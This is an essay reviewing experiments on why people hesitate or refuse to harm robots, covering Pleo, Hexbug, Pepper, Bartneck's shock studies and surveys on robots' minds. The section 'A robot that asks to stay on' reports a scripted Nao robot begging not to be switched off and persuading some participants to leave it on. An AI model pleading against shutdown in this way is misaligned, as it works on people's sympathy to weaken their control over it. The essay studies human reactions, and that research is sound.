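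Eric Mandelbaum objected in *Against Alief* (2013) that if aliefs have the kind of content needed to explain behaviour, they are just beliefs. If he is right, a viewer who winces may believe at some level that Spot is in pain while sincerely denying it. Gendler's answer is that aliefs don't respond to evidence the way beliefs do, so the visitor on the walkway can watch a hundred people cross safely and still tremble.

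Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer, in *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), propose that people treat a social robot much as they treat a puppet, as an object made of plastic and motors that depicts a character. People can attend to either the object or the character and switch quickly between them. Someone can comfort Pleo, a robot baby dinosaur, and then look for its battery compartment without contradicting themselves. When they say that Pleo is hurt, they are talking about the character.

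Chin and colleagues found some suggestive evidence for this. Before the brain study, they asked 63 people online for words describing what the face in each picture was feeling. For robots with a needle in the face, people wrote "pain" 179 times, compared with 167 for humans. They also wrote "broken" 35 times, a word that was not among the ten most common for humans. These answers describe the robot both as a character that feels pain and as an object that can break. However, the question asked what the robot was feeling, so even someone who believed robots feel nothing had to name a feeling or leave the answer blank.

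Clark and Fischer's account explains cases where people knowingly play along, but it is less convincing for objects like washing machines, which nobody designed to depict a character. It also doesn't easily explain people who seem to take the robot's pain literally, such as the woman who took out the bug-like robot's batteries. She may have been playing along, or she may have believed the robot was in pain. Asking her whether it could feel pain might not settle the question, because she could answer about the character rather than the machine.

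These accounts overlap, and none of the experiments above can distinguish between them. A viewer might respond automatically to Pleo's cry, imagine an unhappy dinosaur, and then tell a researcher about the dinosaur's feelings. A better experiment would use the same video but vary what viewers know about it. If they learn that an engineer recorded the cries from an actor, the fiction and depiction accounts predict a weaker response when they attend to the recording, while the alief account predicts that much of the response will remain.

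### Inferring belief from arousal and brain activity

Arousal can show that people who say they feel bad for a robot aren't just saying so to look kind, but it can't show whom the feeling is about. According to The American Scholar, viewers of the torture video felt both pity for Pleo and anger at the person hurting it. Both emotions can raise arousal, so someone who cared only about human character could be just as agitated as someone who thought the dinosaur was suffering.

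Similarly, a brain scan could show that someone believes a robot is in pain only if it revealed a pattern of activity that occurs when people have that belief and doesn't occur when they lack it. Activity in regions that process emotion doesn't meet this standard, since people also respond emotionally to films and novels. So even if viewers' brains responded identically to a tortured robot and a tortured human, this wouldn't show that they believed the robot could suffer.

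A weak response to a robot being hurt is also poor evidence that the viewer thinks it feels nothing. Chin and colleagues found no prefrontal response in students who saw needles in human faces, though the students presumably believed that people feel pain.

Researchers learn more when they measure emotional responses and belief in robot suffering in the same people. Küster and colleagues came close to doing this. They found low pain ratings, and Mattiassi and colleagues found mild but real sympathy, so much of the emotion probably doesn't depend on a considered belief that robots suffer. Belief may still contribute, since lifelike robots may attract both more sympathy and more belief in their feelings, and Wu and colleagues' viewers responded less to faces they took to be robots.

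In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) thinks that robots' appearance and verbal and non-verbal "languages of suffering" are central to explaining why people care about them. He concludes that philosophers should be less certain about moral standing, and does not treat the emotion as a simple mistake. But his explanation does not settle whether a robot deserves concern. A person can accept it and still believe that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, feels nothing, because its cries would move them whether or not it did.

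## Refusing, hesitating and complying when asked to harm a robot

Watching a video of a robot being tortured requires no decision, so researchers have also asked people to harm robots themselves and recorded whether they refuse and how long they hesitate. Most people comply, even when they clearly dislike it. Much of their reluctance may have little to do with the robot.

### The Pleo workshop

In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, Darling (2021) recalls asking a friend to hold her own Pleo up by its tail. A tilt sensor made the robot squirm and cry, and she soon wanted him to put it down. Although she knew exactly how its program worked, she then stroked the robot to comfort it and felt embarrassed.

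In 2013 she and Hannes Gassert, an organiser of the Lift conference in Geneva, ran a harsher exercise with about 30 people at their workshop there. They split the participants into five groups and gave each group a Pleo to play with. The groups named their robots and made them costumes for a fashion show. After about 45 minutes, she and Gassert told everyone to leash the robots to the table legs and go for coffee.

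When the participants came back, the organisers said the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment. People protested, and some tapped their robot softly on the back in the hope that this would do. One woman swept her group's Pleo into her arms. Another sheepishly took out her robot's batteries to spare it the pain. (She is probably the woman in the BBC's story about bug-like robots.)

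The organisers then pulled a tablecloth off a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected some people to say it was just a robot, and had planned to see whether more violent requests would change how many did. But nobody was willing to harm the robots, so the organisers improvised and offered to spare any group's robot if one of its members hit another group's with the hammer. One woman agreed, stopped mid-swing, bent down to pet the dinosaur, and gave up after a second attempt. Finally the organisers threatened to destroy all five robots unless someone struck one of them with the hatchet. A man volunteered his own group's Pleo, and it took several blows before it stopped moving.

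In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that Pleo was an unfeeling machine, and most thought legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. So if they were sincere, they had refused without believing the robot could suffer.

Darling herself says the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, and the participants could see each other, so the early protests made it easier for others to refuse and more embarrassing to hit the toy. They were also giggling, and some may just have been playing along. Worry about other people's property is a poor explanation for the refusals, since the organisers owned the robots and said damage was fine. But people who have just spent time dressing up a toy may not want to wreck it even if they feel no pity for it, just as I would expect some reluctance to smash a sandcastle.

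Darling also describes an informal test from a 2011 episode of the podcast Radiolab. The hosts asked six children, about seven or eight years old, to hold a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. Furby is a furry talking toy that says "Me scared" when held that way. The children put the hamster down after about eight seconds and the Furby after about a minute. They held the doll for about five minutes, until their arms got tired.

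Their reasons were mixed. One child didn't want the Furby to be scared, and another thought it could feel pain "sort of". A third said holding it upside down felt cowardly, which is closer to a worry about one's own character. Six children on a podcast are weak evidence, but the order matches Mattiassi and colleagues' ratings, with the robot somewhere between the animal and the object.

### Hesitating before striking a Hexbug

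Darling later ran a controlled experiment with two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, 101 people each observed a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy that scuttles. The experimenter then put it on a board, where a magnet held it still, handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike the toy. The researchers timed how long people waited after the instruction. They recorded a refusal as one second longer than the longest wait.

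Participants had watched the toy either moving or motionless. Before the instruction, some also read a short text about it, while a control group read nothing. One version of the text named the toy Frank and described it as friendly and easily distracted, adding that it liked red and had played with other bugs the previous week. The other version called it "this object" and said that it had got out of the building and behaved oddly since.

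People waited an average of 5.44 seconds before striking Frank and 6.06 seconds before striking the object with a past, compared with 3.53 seconds when there was no story. These differences only just reached statistical significance, even on one-tailed tests, which are more lenient. The effect came mainly from the motionless toys, for which a story raised the average from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds. A story made no clear difference with moving toys.

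A story about a nameless object made people hesitate about as much as a story about Frank did. This casts some doubt on the idea that people pitied Frank as a little person. The story may instead have made them curious, or made them wonder why anyone would want to smash the object.

Movement made no overall difference to how long people hesitated, although an automatic response to lifelike cues should have made them hesitate longer over the moving toy. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked bugs, which would have made them hesitate less over it. A magnet also held the toy in place when participants had to hit it.

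To test whether hesitation reflects empathy, the researchers gave participants three scales from a standard questionnaire. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, compared with 3.55 for low scorers. Among people who saw a motionless toy, empathic concern correlated moderately with hesitation if they had read a story (0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and slightly negatively if they had not (−0.12).

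The researchers take this as evidence against the explanation that people hesitated because a toy with a story seemed more valuable. It is some evidence, and one participant wrote of feeling "sympathy with him" after reading the profile. But considerate people may also be more careful with a laboratory's belongings, especially when someone has clearly grown attached to one of them. The toy's value can't have been very high, though, since every participant received a Hexbug as payment.

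The questionnaire also provides a rough test of the view that people respond to robots as they do to fictional characters. If that view is right, people who score high on a scale of how readily they identify with characters in novels and films should hesitate longer. High scorers did wait a little longer than low scorers (5.59 versus 4.33 seconds), but the difference was not statistically significant. Rosenthal-von der Pütten's team had found a link with this scale among viewers of the Pleo videos, so perhaps the comparison with fiction fits watching a robot being mistreated better than being asked to strike one.

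### Bartneck's experiments

Christoph Bartneck's experiments are the usual counterexample to the Pleo workshop. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes. The student was an actor who received no shocks but eventually begged the volunteers to stop, and the experimenter urged reluctant volunteers to continue. Bartneck and his colleagues put a robot in the student's place.

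When Bartneck's team reproduced a version of Milgram's experiment with a robot receiving the shocks, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts. According to Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, only 40% did so in Milgram's own run of that version. In his best-known version, 65% did. The participants who shocked the robot nevertheless showed compassion for it and were generally uncomfortable.

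If the participants had thought that the robot suffered as a person would, at least a few of them would probably have stopped. Their compliance is good evidence that they did not strongly believe the robot felt pain, but their discomfort could still come from a vague suspicion that it felt something, or from an automatic response. Their compliance is weaker evidence against a concern for human character, because someone who thinks cruelty to robots is corrupting may not consider it cruel to follow a scientist's instructions for a few minutes.

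To make the dilemma harder, Bartneck and Jun Hu asked participants to "kill" the robot in a further experiment in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008). They also wanted to know whether a more intelligent robot would be treated better. In a study of this kind from 2007, participants had to destroy a small robot called a Microbug with a hammer. Horstmann and colleagues report that all of them did, and that most giggled or laughed while hitting it. They suggest that the laughter released tension, as it seems to have done for some of Milgram's volunteers. They also doubt that people apply social rules to the Microbug, which looked nothing like a person.

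People hit the robot fewer times when it behaved intelligently, though Darling and colleagues note limitations to this result. An intelligent robot may seem more alive, but it also seems more expensive, and people may have held back for either reason.

In another of the 2007 studies, people played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to switch it off. They hesitated about three times as long if the robot had made intelligent suggestions in an agreeable way. Bartneck's team argued that people must have perceived the robot as alive, since otherwise switching it off "would not matter". But the team never asked participants whether it seemed alive. Riddoch and Cross (2021) point out in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* that Bartneck and Hu later conceded this assumption had no empirical basis and was meant to stimulate discussion.

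The difference between the workshop and these experiments may well be partly due to the robots, because Pleo looks like a baby animal with big eyes and a Microbug is a gadget. But the participants in Geneva had also spent most of an hour treating Pleo as a pet, and they had allies in the room. Nobody has run the comparison in which people meet Pleo alone in a laboratory and an experimenter calmly hands them a hammer.

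### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues gave people a choice instead of an order. They analysed data from 85 volunteers, mostly students, after excluding four because of technical problems. Each volunteer spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter secretly chose Nao's replies from another room. The robot joked and talked about its own tastes with half of the volunteers, and stuck to the task with the rest.

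A voice from a loudspeaker then said that the data needed saving and that volunteers could switch off the robot if they wanted to. In half the sessions Nao responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared it would "not brighten up again".

Of the 43 people who heard the robot, Nao, object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. Whether Nao had spent ten minutes in friendly talk with them beforehand made no significant difference to this choice.

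Those who did switch Nao off took an average of 10 seconds to try if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. (The researchers started timing after the robot had finished speaking.) The longest waits came from people who had worked with the businesslike robot and then heard it plead:

| Robot's manner | Objected | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

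The researchers had predicted that people would wait longest for the chatty robot. They think sudden emotion from a machine that had shown none confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. This seems right, and it makes waiting time a doubtful measure of sympathy. People enthusiastic about technology also waited longer when the businesslike robot objected or when they had dealt only with its businesslike manner, perhaps because they were curious what it would do next. People who disliked robots switched it off at about the same speed whatever it had said or done.

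People liked the chatty Nao more. Those who liked the robot more felt more stressed afterwards but didn't hesitate longer.

The 14 people who left Nao on wrote down their reasons, and some gave more than one. The researchers chose the categories below, and the last column compares them with the five explanations for public concern.

| Reason | People | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Felt sorry for Nao because of its fear | 8 | Belief in suffering, or an automatic response |
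| Did not want to act against its will | 6 | Concern for the robot, but not for its pain |
| Had a free choice | 3 | None |
| Wanted to see if the interaction would continue | 2 | None |
| Afraid of doing something wrong | 2 | Possibly loss to the owner |
| Surprised by the objection | 1 | None |

Most of these people gave a reason about the robot, but they were mostly repeating what Nao had just told them, that it was frightened and wanted to stay on. Their reasons may therefore not show concern for the robot's welfare. People can also talk about the character Nao plays without thinking that the machine is afraid, and the researchers did not ask whether these people believed it was.

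The six people's appeal to Nao's will doesn't quite fit any of the five explanations. Someone can think it wrong to override another's wishes even when doing so causes no pain, as when a doctor treats a patient who has refused. Or these six people may just have followed the ordinary rule of manners against doing something to someone who has asked you not to. Nass and Reeves would expect people to apply such a rule to a talking machine without considering whether it has a will.

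Only one of the published answers mentions character, and none of the categories is about becoming crueller. A 21-year-old man wrote that "as a good human" you do not put anything or anyone in a position to experience fear. But his objection still depends on the robot's fear, so he would lose this reason if he were certain that Nao couldn't be afraid. The claims that mistreating a robot corrupts or reveals a person's character are supposed to hold even then.

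The sorting covers only people who left Nao on. The 30 who switched off a pleading robot also explained their choice, but the paper does not report their explanations. Some of them may have felt just as sorry for the robot. On a scale from 1 to 101, volunteers rated their scruples about switching Nao off at 39 on average, with very wide variation.

I'm also not sure that the plea worked only by arousing pity. Participants had just heard over the loudspeaker that data needed saving, and if any device warns that it may not start again, it is sensible to leave it on. A laptop displaying the same warning would have been a useful comparison. Horstmann and colleagues suggest comparing the robot with a non-interactive device.

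### Paying to avoid a robot's cries

People lost nothing by leaving Nao on, but sparing the robot in Wieringa's experiment meant a little extra work. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* explains that the longer participants shook the robot, the less of a boring task they had to do. Most chose the task over shaking a robot that made pitiful sounds.

Whatever its basis, concern about mistreating robots can change what people do, even when kindness is inconvenient. In other tests, people who had shaken a robot that seemed to be in pain were less willing to shake it again, and Wieringa says people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that seems distressed.

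As with the Pleo videos, though, people may have chosen the boring task just because they disliked the noise. Guilt is harder to explain this way, because an irritating noise doesn't make people feel guilty.

Most participants agreed that robots should respond realistically to mistreatment, because this signals that violence is not acceptable. This view concerns human character, and participants could hold it without thinking that the robot feels anything. But it is an opinion about what robots should teach people, and it doesn't show why the same participants stopped shaking the robot.

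These results need caution because the university's account doesn't give the number of participants or any figures. The university announced Wieringa's thesis defence in autumn 2024, when heise's *Study* described the thesis as unpublished. Her experiments in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* used written stories about harm to robots, so they can't confirm what people do when holding a robot.

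### Property, authority and guessing what the experimenter wants

Riddoch and Cross made the most direct attempt to find out why people hesitate, by interviewing them immediately after asking them to hit a robot. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid 120 cm tall with big eyes and a childlike voice. Participants drew it, watched it mime playing a saxophone, and discussed a shopping list with it for a few minutes.

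The experimenter later handed participants safety goggles and a metal mallet. She said this Pepper was one of ten shatterproof robots that would break safely, and told participants their task was to give it "one hard hit on the head". As soon as they stood up to do it, she stopped them and asked what they had been thinking. All but three of the 65 people in the analysis, who were aged 18 to 83, agreed to hit Pepper.

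They gave many reasons for hesitating:

- 30 needed time to process the instruction, which came after a dull computer task.
- 30 disliked destroying property in general.
- 25 were worried about the cost of the robot, although only three wondered whether they would have to pay.
- 19 thought that breaking it would be wasteful or unnecessary.
- 18 were distracted by the mallet, which was heavier than they had expected.
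- 13 worried that the robot might react, for instance by screaming or hitting back.

Concern for property, which hardly matters in the Spot video, is therefore common when people have to swing the mallet themselves. One participant said they would be just as puzzled if someone told them to smash a toaster that engineers had worked hard to perfect. This concern is about waste and doesn't require sympathy for the machine.

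Other people did care about Pepper. Sixteen felt some connection to it after ten minutes, and nine saw the situation as an unfair contest with something weaker, such as a child or a puppy. One of the nine described it as hitting "because 'I'm big you're small'". This person may have been worried about hurting Pepper or about being a bully, and may not have separated the two. About half the sample (33 people) described Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. This doesn't show how many believed Pepper could feel pain, because the category would include someone who only called the robot "she".

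The ten people who most clearly described a bond did not differ significantly from the others in empathy or in their general tendency to anthropomorphise. This is a little at odds with the Hexbug result, but the group was very small, and feeling a bond isn't the same as hesitating.

Seven people reported no emotion, and five were excited about breaking something supposedly shatterproof. One of these five had wanted to hit the robot but was later embarrassed by the excitement and began to question their own morality. This person was applying to themselves the claim that harming a robot reveals something about a person's character.

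Compliance is just as hard to interpret as hesitation. Thirty-seven people said they did not want to hit Pepper but thought it was an essential part of the experiment. One said they would have refused if it had been the experimenter's own robot at home, because there would have been no reason to hit it. Twenty planned to give the robot only a light tap, much like the participants in Geneva. Thirty-one were relieved when the experimenter stopped them.

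The instructions help explain the refusal rates across these studies. About 5% of people refused to hit Pepper on the head with a mallet, while 30% declined to press Nao's off switch after it objected, even though hitting a robot is surely worse than switching it off. The people asked to hit Pepper had a task and a scientist waiting for them to do it, whereas the people with Nao were alone in the room and had permission to do as they liked. Nao also begged, while Pepper said nothing, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

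Participants also try to work out what an experiment is about from cues, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and behave accordingly. Six participants in the Pepper experiment wondered whether the instruction was a joke, four suspected a test of their morals, and three thought of Milgram. Someone who suspects a test of obedience may refuse in order to pass it, while someone who suspects a test of cooperation may comply. Some volunteers in the Nao experiment must also have become suspicious when the robot suddenly begged for its life.

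### Aversion to the act itself

People may also recoil from a violent action even when they know it harms nobody. Fiery Cushman and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked participants to perform pretend attacks that the participants knew would hurt nobody, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face or smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table.

Cushman and colleagues measured vasoconstriction, a narrowing of the blood vessels that accompanies some kinds of stress. It increased more in people who performed the pretend attacks than in people who watched the attacks or performed harmless actions that took the same physical effort. If only the thought of a victim had upset the participants, watching should have upset them about as much as performing the attacks. They conclude that people have an aversion to harmful actions that goes beyond empathy for the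 victim.

A plausible reason is that people learn early to connect movements such as stabbing and clubbing with terrible results, so the movement feels bad even without the result. This closely resembles Gendler's alief, except that the trigger is the person's own movement. Someone could stop mid-swing over a Pleo for this reason without thinking that the robot will suffer, that hitting it will make them crueller, or that the blow would reveal anything about them.

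The experiment involved no robots, and the social awkwardness of pretending to shoot a stranger in the face could itself raise stress. Still, it shows that people can feel bodily distress about doing harm without believing they are causing any. Mel Slater and colleagues found something similar in 2006 when they repeated Milgram's experiment with a computer-generated woman as the student. People who could see and hear her reacted as if they were shocking a real person, although they knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

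Aversion to the act itself fits the Pleo workshop well. People there would scold and tap the robots but not swing a hammer at them, and the one who had volunteered to swing it couldn't finish. It also fits the finding that nearly everyone was willing to switch off a silent Nao, since pressing a button doesn't resemble violence.

But it can't explain the differences within the other experiments, where everyone had to perform the same action. Participants were given the same mallet whether or not the Hexbug had a story, and the same button whether or not Nao pleaded, and Wieringa's participants shook silent and whining robots alike. Something about the robot, or about what people thought they were doing to it, must have made the same movement harder. Researchers could measure how much the movement matters by letting people destroy a crying Pleo either with a hammer or by pressing a button that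 crushes it in the next room. People worried about its pain should find both equally hard, while people who recoil from the act should much prefer the button.

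## Whether people believe the robot can suffer

Researchers who told people to hit a robot with a mallet or switch it off mostly didn't ask them whether the robot could feel anything. Other psychologists have asked this, usually after people read a short story about a robot. Most adults say the robot can't feel pain but still condemn the person who mistreats it. Beliefs about robots' minds affect which robots people want to protect, and young children attribute feelings to robots much more readily than adults do.

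### Measuring mind perception

Psychologists call how much mind people attribute to something "mind perception". The usual way to measure it comes from a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who asked people to judge more than a dozen beings, including humans of different ages, a chimpanzee, a dog, a frog, God and a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Respondents thought the robot had some agency but very little experience.

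They also held beings with more agency responsible for their actions, and thought beings with more experience deserved more protection from harm.

Researchers now often list 18 capacities, such as pain, hunger and memory, and ask people how far they agree that a robot has each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. An average across the list can be misleading, because someone who thinks a robot remembers and plans very well may also think it feels nothing. The pain question is the most useful for deciding whether people object to mistreatment because they think the robot suffers.

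### How a wrong can create a victim

According to the theory of dyadic morality, which Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner helped develop, people can first judge that hurting a robot is wrong and then conclude that it can suffer. The theory holds that people think of a moral act as involving an agent who intends something and a patient who feels the result. If they see an obvious wrongdoer but no obvious victim, they infer a victim. Gray and his colleagues call this dyadic completion.

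In one of their experiments, people judged acts that seemed impure but harmed nobody. Participants saw more victims when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. This suggests that people automatically see a victim and that reflection can partly undo this.

On this theory, disgust at a man who stabs a robot out of spite could be enough to produce the harm-made mind effect.

*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) tested the idea on victims whose minds were absent or in doubt. In four experiments, people read about intentional harm to a patient in a vegetative state, a robot or a corpse. In the patient story, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a nurse deliberately unplugged the patient's food supply, while the comparison group read that she did her job satisfactorily.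 In the robot story, a scientist stabbed a "highly complex social robot" named George with a scalpel.

Readers attributed more mind to the victims, including more capacity for pain, when someone had harmed them on purpose, but accidental harm did not have the same effect. In a fifth experiment, the victim was an ordinary conscious person, and harm reduced the mind that readers attributed to them. Ward and colleagues linked this to dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to people, and concluded that the effect of harm depends on how much mind the victim seemed to have beforehand.

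The press release says that people attributed "full" minds to the victims, including the ability to plan for the future. If this means that readers thought George had a mind like theirs, a later experiment with the same story shows that the claim goes too far.

### Condemning harm while denying pain

Wieringa and her colleagues repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and 677 people, in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. In the first experiment, some people read that Dr Richardson, the caretaker of a robot called George, frequently stabbed a scalpel into its sensors because he envied its creator. Others read that he frequently re-oiled its circuits. The original story gave George "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing happiness and fear, and the researchers also wrote a version in which it had none.

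Readers then rated how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These were the averages:

| | Experiment 1, harmed | Experiment 1, cared for | Experiment 2, harmed | Experiment 2, cared for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George with emotional abilities | 2.95 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| George without them | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in every comparison, so the harm-made mind effect is probably real. But the largest increase was only 0.59 points, and every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4, meaning that readers on average still disagreed that George could feel pain.

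Readers' moral judgments changed much more. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), they rated Dr Richardson's behaviour at 2.33 when he stabbed George and 5.14 when he re-oiled him. In the second experiment the ratings were 2.72 and 5.15. Readers also used 16 statements, such as "James tries to help others", to rate how prosocial he was in general, and they rated him much lower when he harmed the robot.

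The researchers compared these effects using partial eta squared, which is the variation in ratings associated with one difference between groups, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation among people who read the same thing.

For example, the average wrongness ratings in the first experiment were 2.33 and 5.14, each about 1.4 points from their midpoint. Squaring that distance gives about 1.97. Ratings also varied among people who read about the same treatment, with an average squared distance of about 1.63 from their group's mean. Dividing 1.97 by the sum of 1.97 and 1.63 gives 0.55. The average pain ratings were only about 0.3 points apart. Half of that difference, squared, is about 0.02, and the variation among people who read the same story was about 2.2, so the same calculation gives roughly 0.01.

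| Effect of harm on | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's capacity for pain | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrongness of the behaviour | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Abuser's prosociality | 0.36 | 0.22 |

This contrast is a little unfair. The stories differ in what Dr Richardson did, so it's no surprise that they changed opinions of him and his behaviour more than opinions about what George can feel. Someone could also condemn the stabbing because they already thought George could feel pain, without the stabbing changing that belief.

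The two versions of George provide a better test. Among people who read about the stabbing, giving George emotional abilities raised the pain ratings by 0.86 points in the first experiment and 1.16 in the second. If belief in pain were the main reason for condemning Dr Richardson, readers should have judged him clearly more harshly for stabbing the emotional robot. Wieringa and colleagues found no significant difference in how harshly readers judged him for stabbing either version, in either experiment.

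Both tests came close to significance, though (p = 0.079 and 0.082), and the averages differed in the predicted direction. The published statistics imply that George's emotional abilities widened the gap between harm and kind treatment by roughly 0.4 points out of 2.8 in the first experiment and 0.3 out of 2.4 in the second. So belief in his pain may add to the condemnation, but most of that condemnation remains when George has no emotional abilities and readers give him almost the lowest possible pain ratings.

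Judgments of Dr Richardson's character show a similar pattern. In the second experiment, readers thought him slightly more prosocial for looking after the emotional George than the unemotional one (3.40 versus 3.06 on a five-point scale). When he stabbed George, these ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions of the robot. The revealing claim would predict this, since a man who enjoys or excuses cruelty shows the same character whether or not his victim can feel it.

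But the motives in the stories weaken that conclusion. Dr Richardson harmed the robot out of envy in the first experiment, and in the second because he was bored with the work of keeping it running. Readers might think equally badly of a man who repeatedly stabbed a colleague's laptop out of envy. No participants read about harm to an ordinary object, so the experiments can't show that the robot mattered.

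The comparison with kind treatment also exaggerates the condemnation. Readers rated re-oiling George as better than neutral, so about 1.1 points of the 2.8-point gap reflect praise for the caretaker. A story in which Dr Richardson left the robot alone would have been a better baseline.

Loss to an owner or maker is a less likely explanation for readers' condemnation. In the first story, the creator whom Dr Richardson envied was an obvious human victim. In the second, Dr Richardson was himself the creator, and readers still condemned him, though slightly less. Some readers of the first story may have objected on the creator's behalf, but the small drop could also be due to the different motive or the different participants.

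### Whether harm also takes mind away

The paper's title comes from another result. Harm did not significantly change the total amount of mind readers attributed to George. In the first experiment, the emotional George scored 3.76 out of 7 when harmed and 3.82 when cared for, both far below the full mind described in the press release.

Wieringa and colleagues split this null result into two opposing effects. Reading about harm made people rate George's capacity for pain higher, and people who rated it higher also attributed more mind to him. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about harm attributed less mind to him. The two effects were +0.13 and −0.18 in the first experiment and +0.20 and −0.21 in the second, so they roughly cancelled out.

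The researchers suggest that readers may have denied George's mind to justify the harm, as some people who eat meat deny that animals have minds. Alternatively, readers may have automatically seen George as a victim before reminding themselves that he was a machine. They also suggest that people find a robot with feelings eerie and deny its mind to reduce their discomfort.

A simpler explanation is that the story changed only people's answers about pain. The harm story mentions sensors, which might make readers slightly more willing to say George can feel pain without changing whether they think he has hopes or gets hungry. People who think robots feel more pain also generally attribute more mind to them. If harm raises only the pain ratings, this analysis will produce a positive effect through pain and a negative effect that cancels it, even though nobody has dehumanised George. The result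 is therefore weak evidence that harm makes people deny a robot's mind.

### A wound and a threat

Pictures can show an injury and bad intentions separately. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed each of 253 people a computer-generated face, either human or robotic. Some faces had a burn, and a hand in front of each face held either a taser or a flower.

A burn on the face made people think the robot or human could feel more pain, and they reported more empathy for it. When the picture showed a taser, for example, the robot's pain rating was 2.77 with a burn and 2.19 without one. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference to pain or empathy ratings, but it made a large difference to moral judgments. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), people rated pointing a taser at the robot at 3.63 and offering it a flower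 at 4.35. For the human, the ratings were 2.29 and 5.07.

So people's pity depended on the robot's injury, while their disapproval depended on the motive behind the act. This fits poorly with dyadic morality, which seems to predict that a robot facing a taser will look more capable of pain than one receiving a flower. Küster and Swiderska point out that the theory could still hold if both gestures count as moral acts and so make people see someone on the receiving end.

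However, the pictures didn't show who caused the burn. Viewers had no reason to blame the person holding the taser for an existing injury, so it isn't surprising that the burn barely changed their moral judgments. If they had seen that person cause the burn, their pity and disapproval might have changed together. Viewers also rated using the taser on the robot as close to neutral, so there was little disapproval to explain.

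### Where attributed minds make a difference

People don't condemn all harm to machines equally, and the minds they attribute to the machines are part of the reason.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,163 Americans compared pairs of imaginary artificial beings and said which it would be more wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices. The descriptions listed seven features from a set of eleven, and a computer set the level of each feature at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one matters when people also know about the others.

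The figures below show how much each feature increased the chance that people would choose a being as the worse one to harm. Most compare having the feature "to a great extent" with having it "not at all".

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 24 |
| Expresses emotions | 22 |
| Recognises emotions in others | 18 |
| Cooperates with humans | 18 |
| Has a humanlike body (versus no body) | 16 |
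| Tries to avoid damage | 12 |
| Acts autonomously | 11 |
| Communicates in human language | 11 |
| Runs a complex program | 9 |
| Is very intelligent (versus somewhat) | 8 |

Beings made for companionship were also 8 to 12 points more likely to be people's choice than beings made for business, entertainment or experiments.

Expressing emotions came second, which fits the view that people want to protect whatever seems able to suffer. But acting on moral judgments mattered just as much, and a being could do that without feeling anything. Perhaps people think a well-behaved machine deserves better treatment, much as they feel worse about an injury to a kind person than to a cruel one. A humanlike body mattered even when people already had information about the being's abilities. Trying to avoid damage, which sounds closest to feeling pain, mattered only about half as much as expressing emotions.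 But avoiding damage is an ambiguous sign of pain, since a robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs also does it.

Ladak and colleagues conclude that people give more moral consideration to machines that seem more human in mind, body or behaviour. They deliberately described only what an observer could see, so the experiment doesn't test belief in suffering directly. It also measures only which being people think it is worse to harm. People had to choose one each time even if they thought harming either was fine, so someone could say that breaking a sad robot is worse than breaking a cheerful one without caring about either. Those who thought harming a machine could never be wrong made much the same choices as everyone else.

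Experiments about sexual assault on robots instead measure how much people blame the attacker. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*, describes four studies by Anastasiia Grigoreva, Joshua Rottman and Arber Tasimi. In the first, 790 people read about sex robots that could think and plan, could feel, or were merely mechanical. They blamed the attacker more, and wanted him punished more, when the robot could think and plan or could feel. A second study, in which 389 people read a story written as a news article, had a similar result.

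In both studies, the increase in blame went along with a belief that the robot was more vulnerable to harm, and in the first study also with a belief that it could consent. The belief about consent resembles the reason some people gave for leaving Nao on, which was that they did not want to act against its will. Neither requires thinking that the robot can feel pain. Blaming the attacker could also come first and lead people to see his victim as more vulnerable, as dyadic morality predicts.

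These results seem to conflict with Wieringa and colleagues' finding that George's emotional abilities barely affected condemnation. The type of wrong may explain the difference. Stabbing a robot out of envy looks bad whatever the robot is like, but it is hard to see how anyone could sexually assault a machine with no mind. People may therefore need to attribute some mind to a robot before they recognise sexually assaulting it as a wrong.

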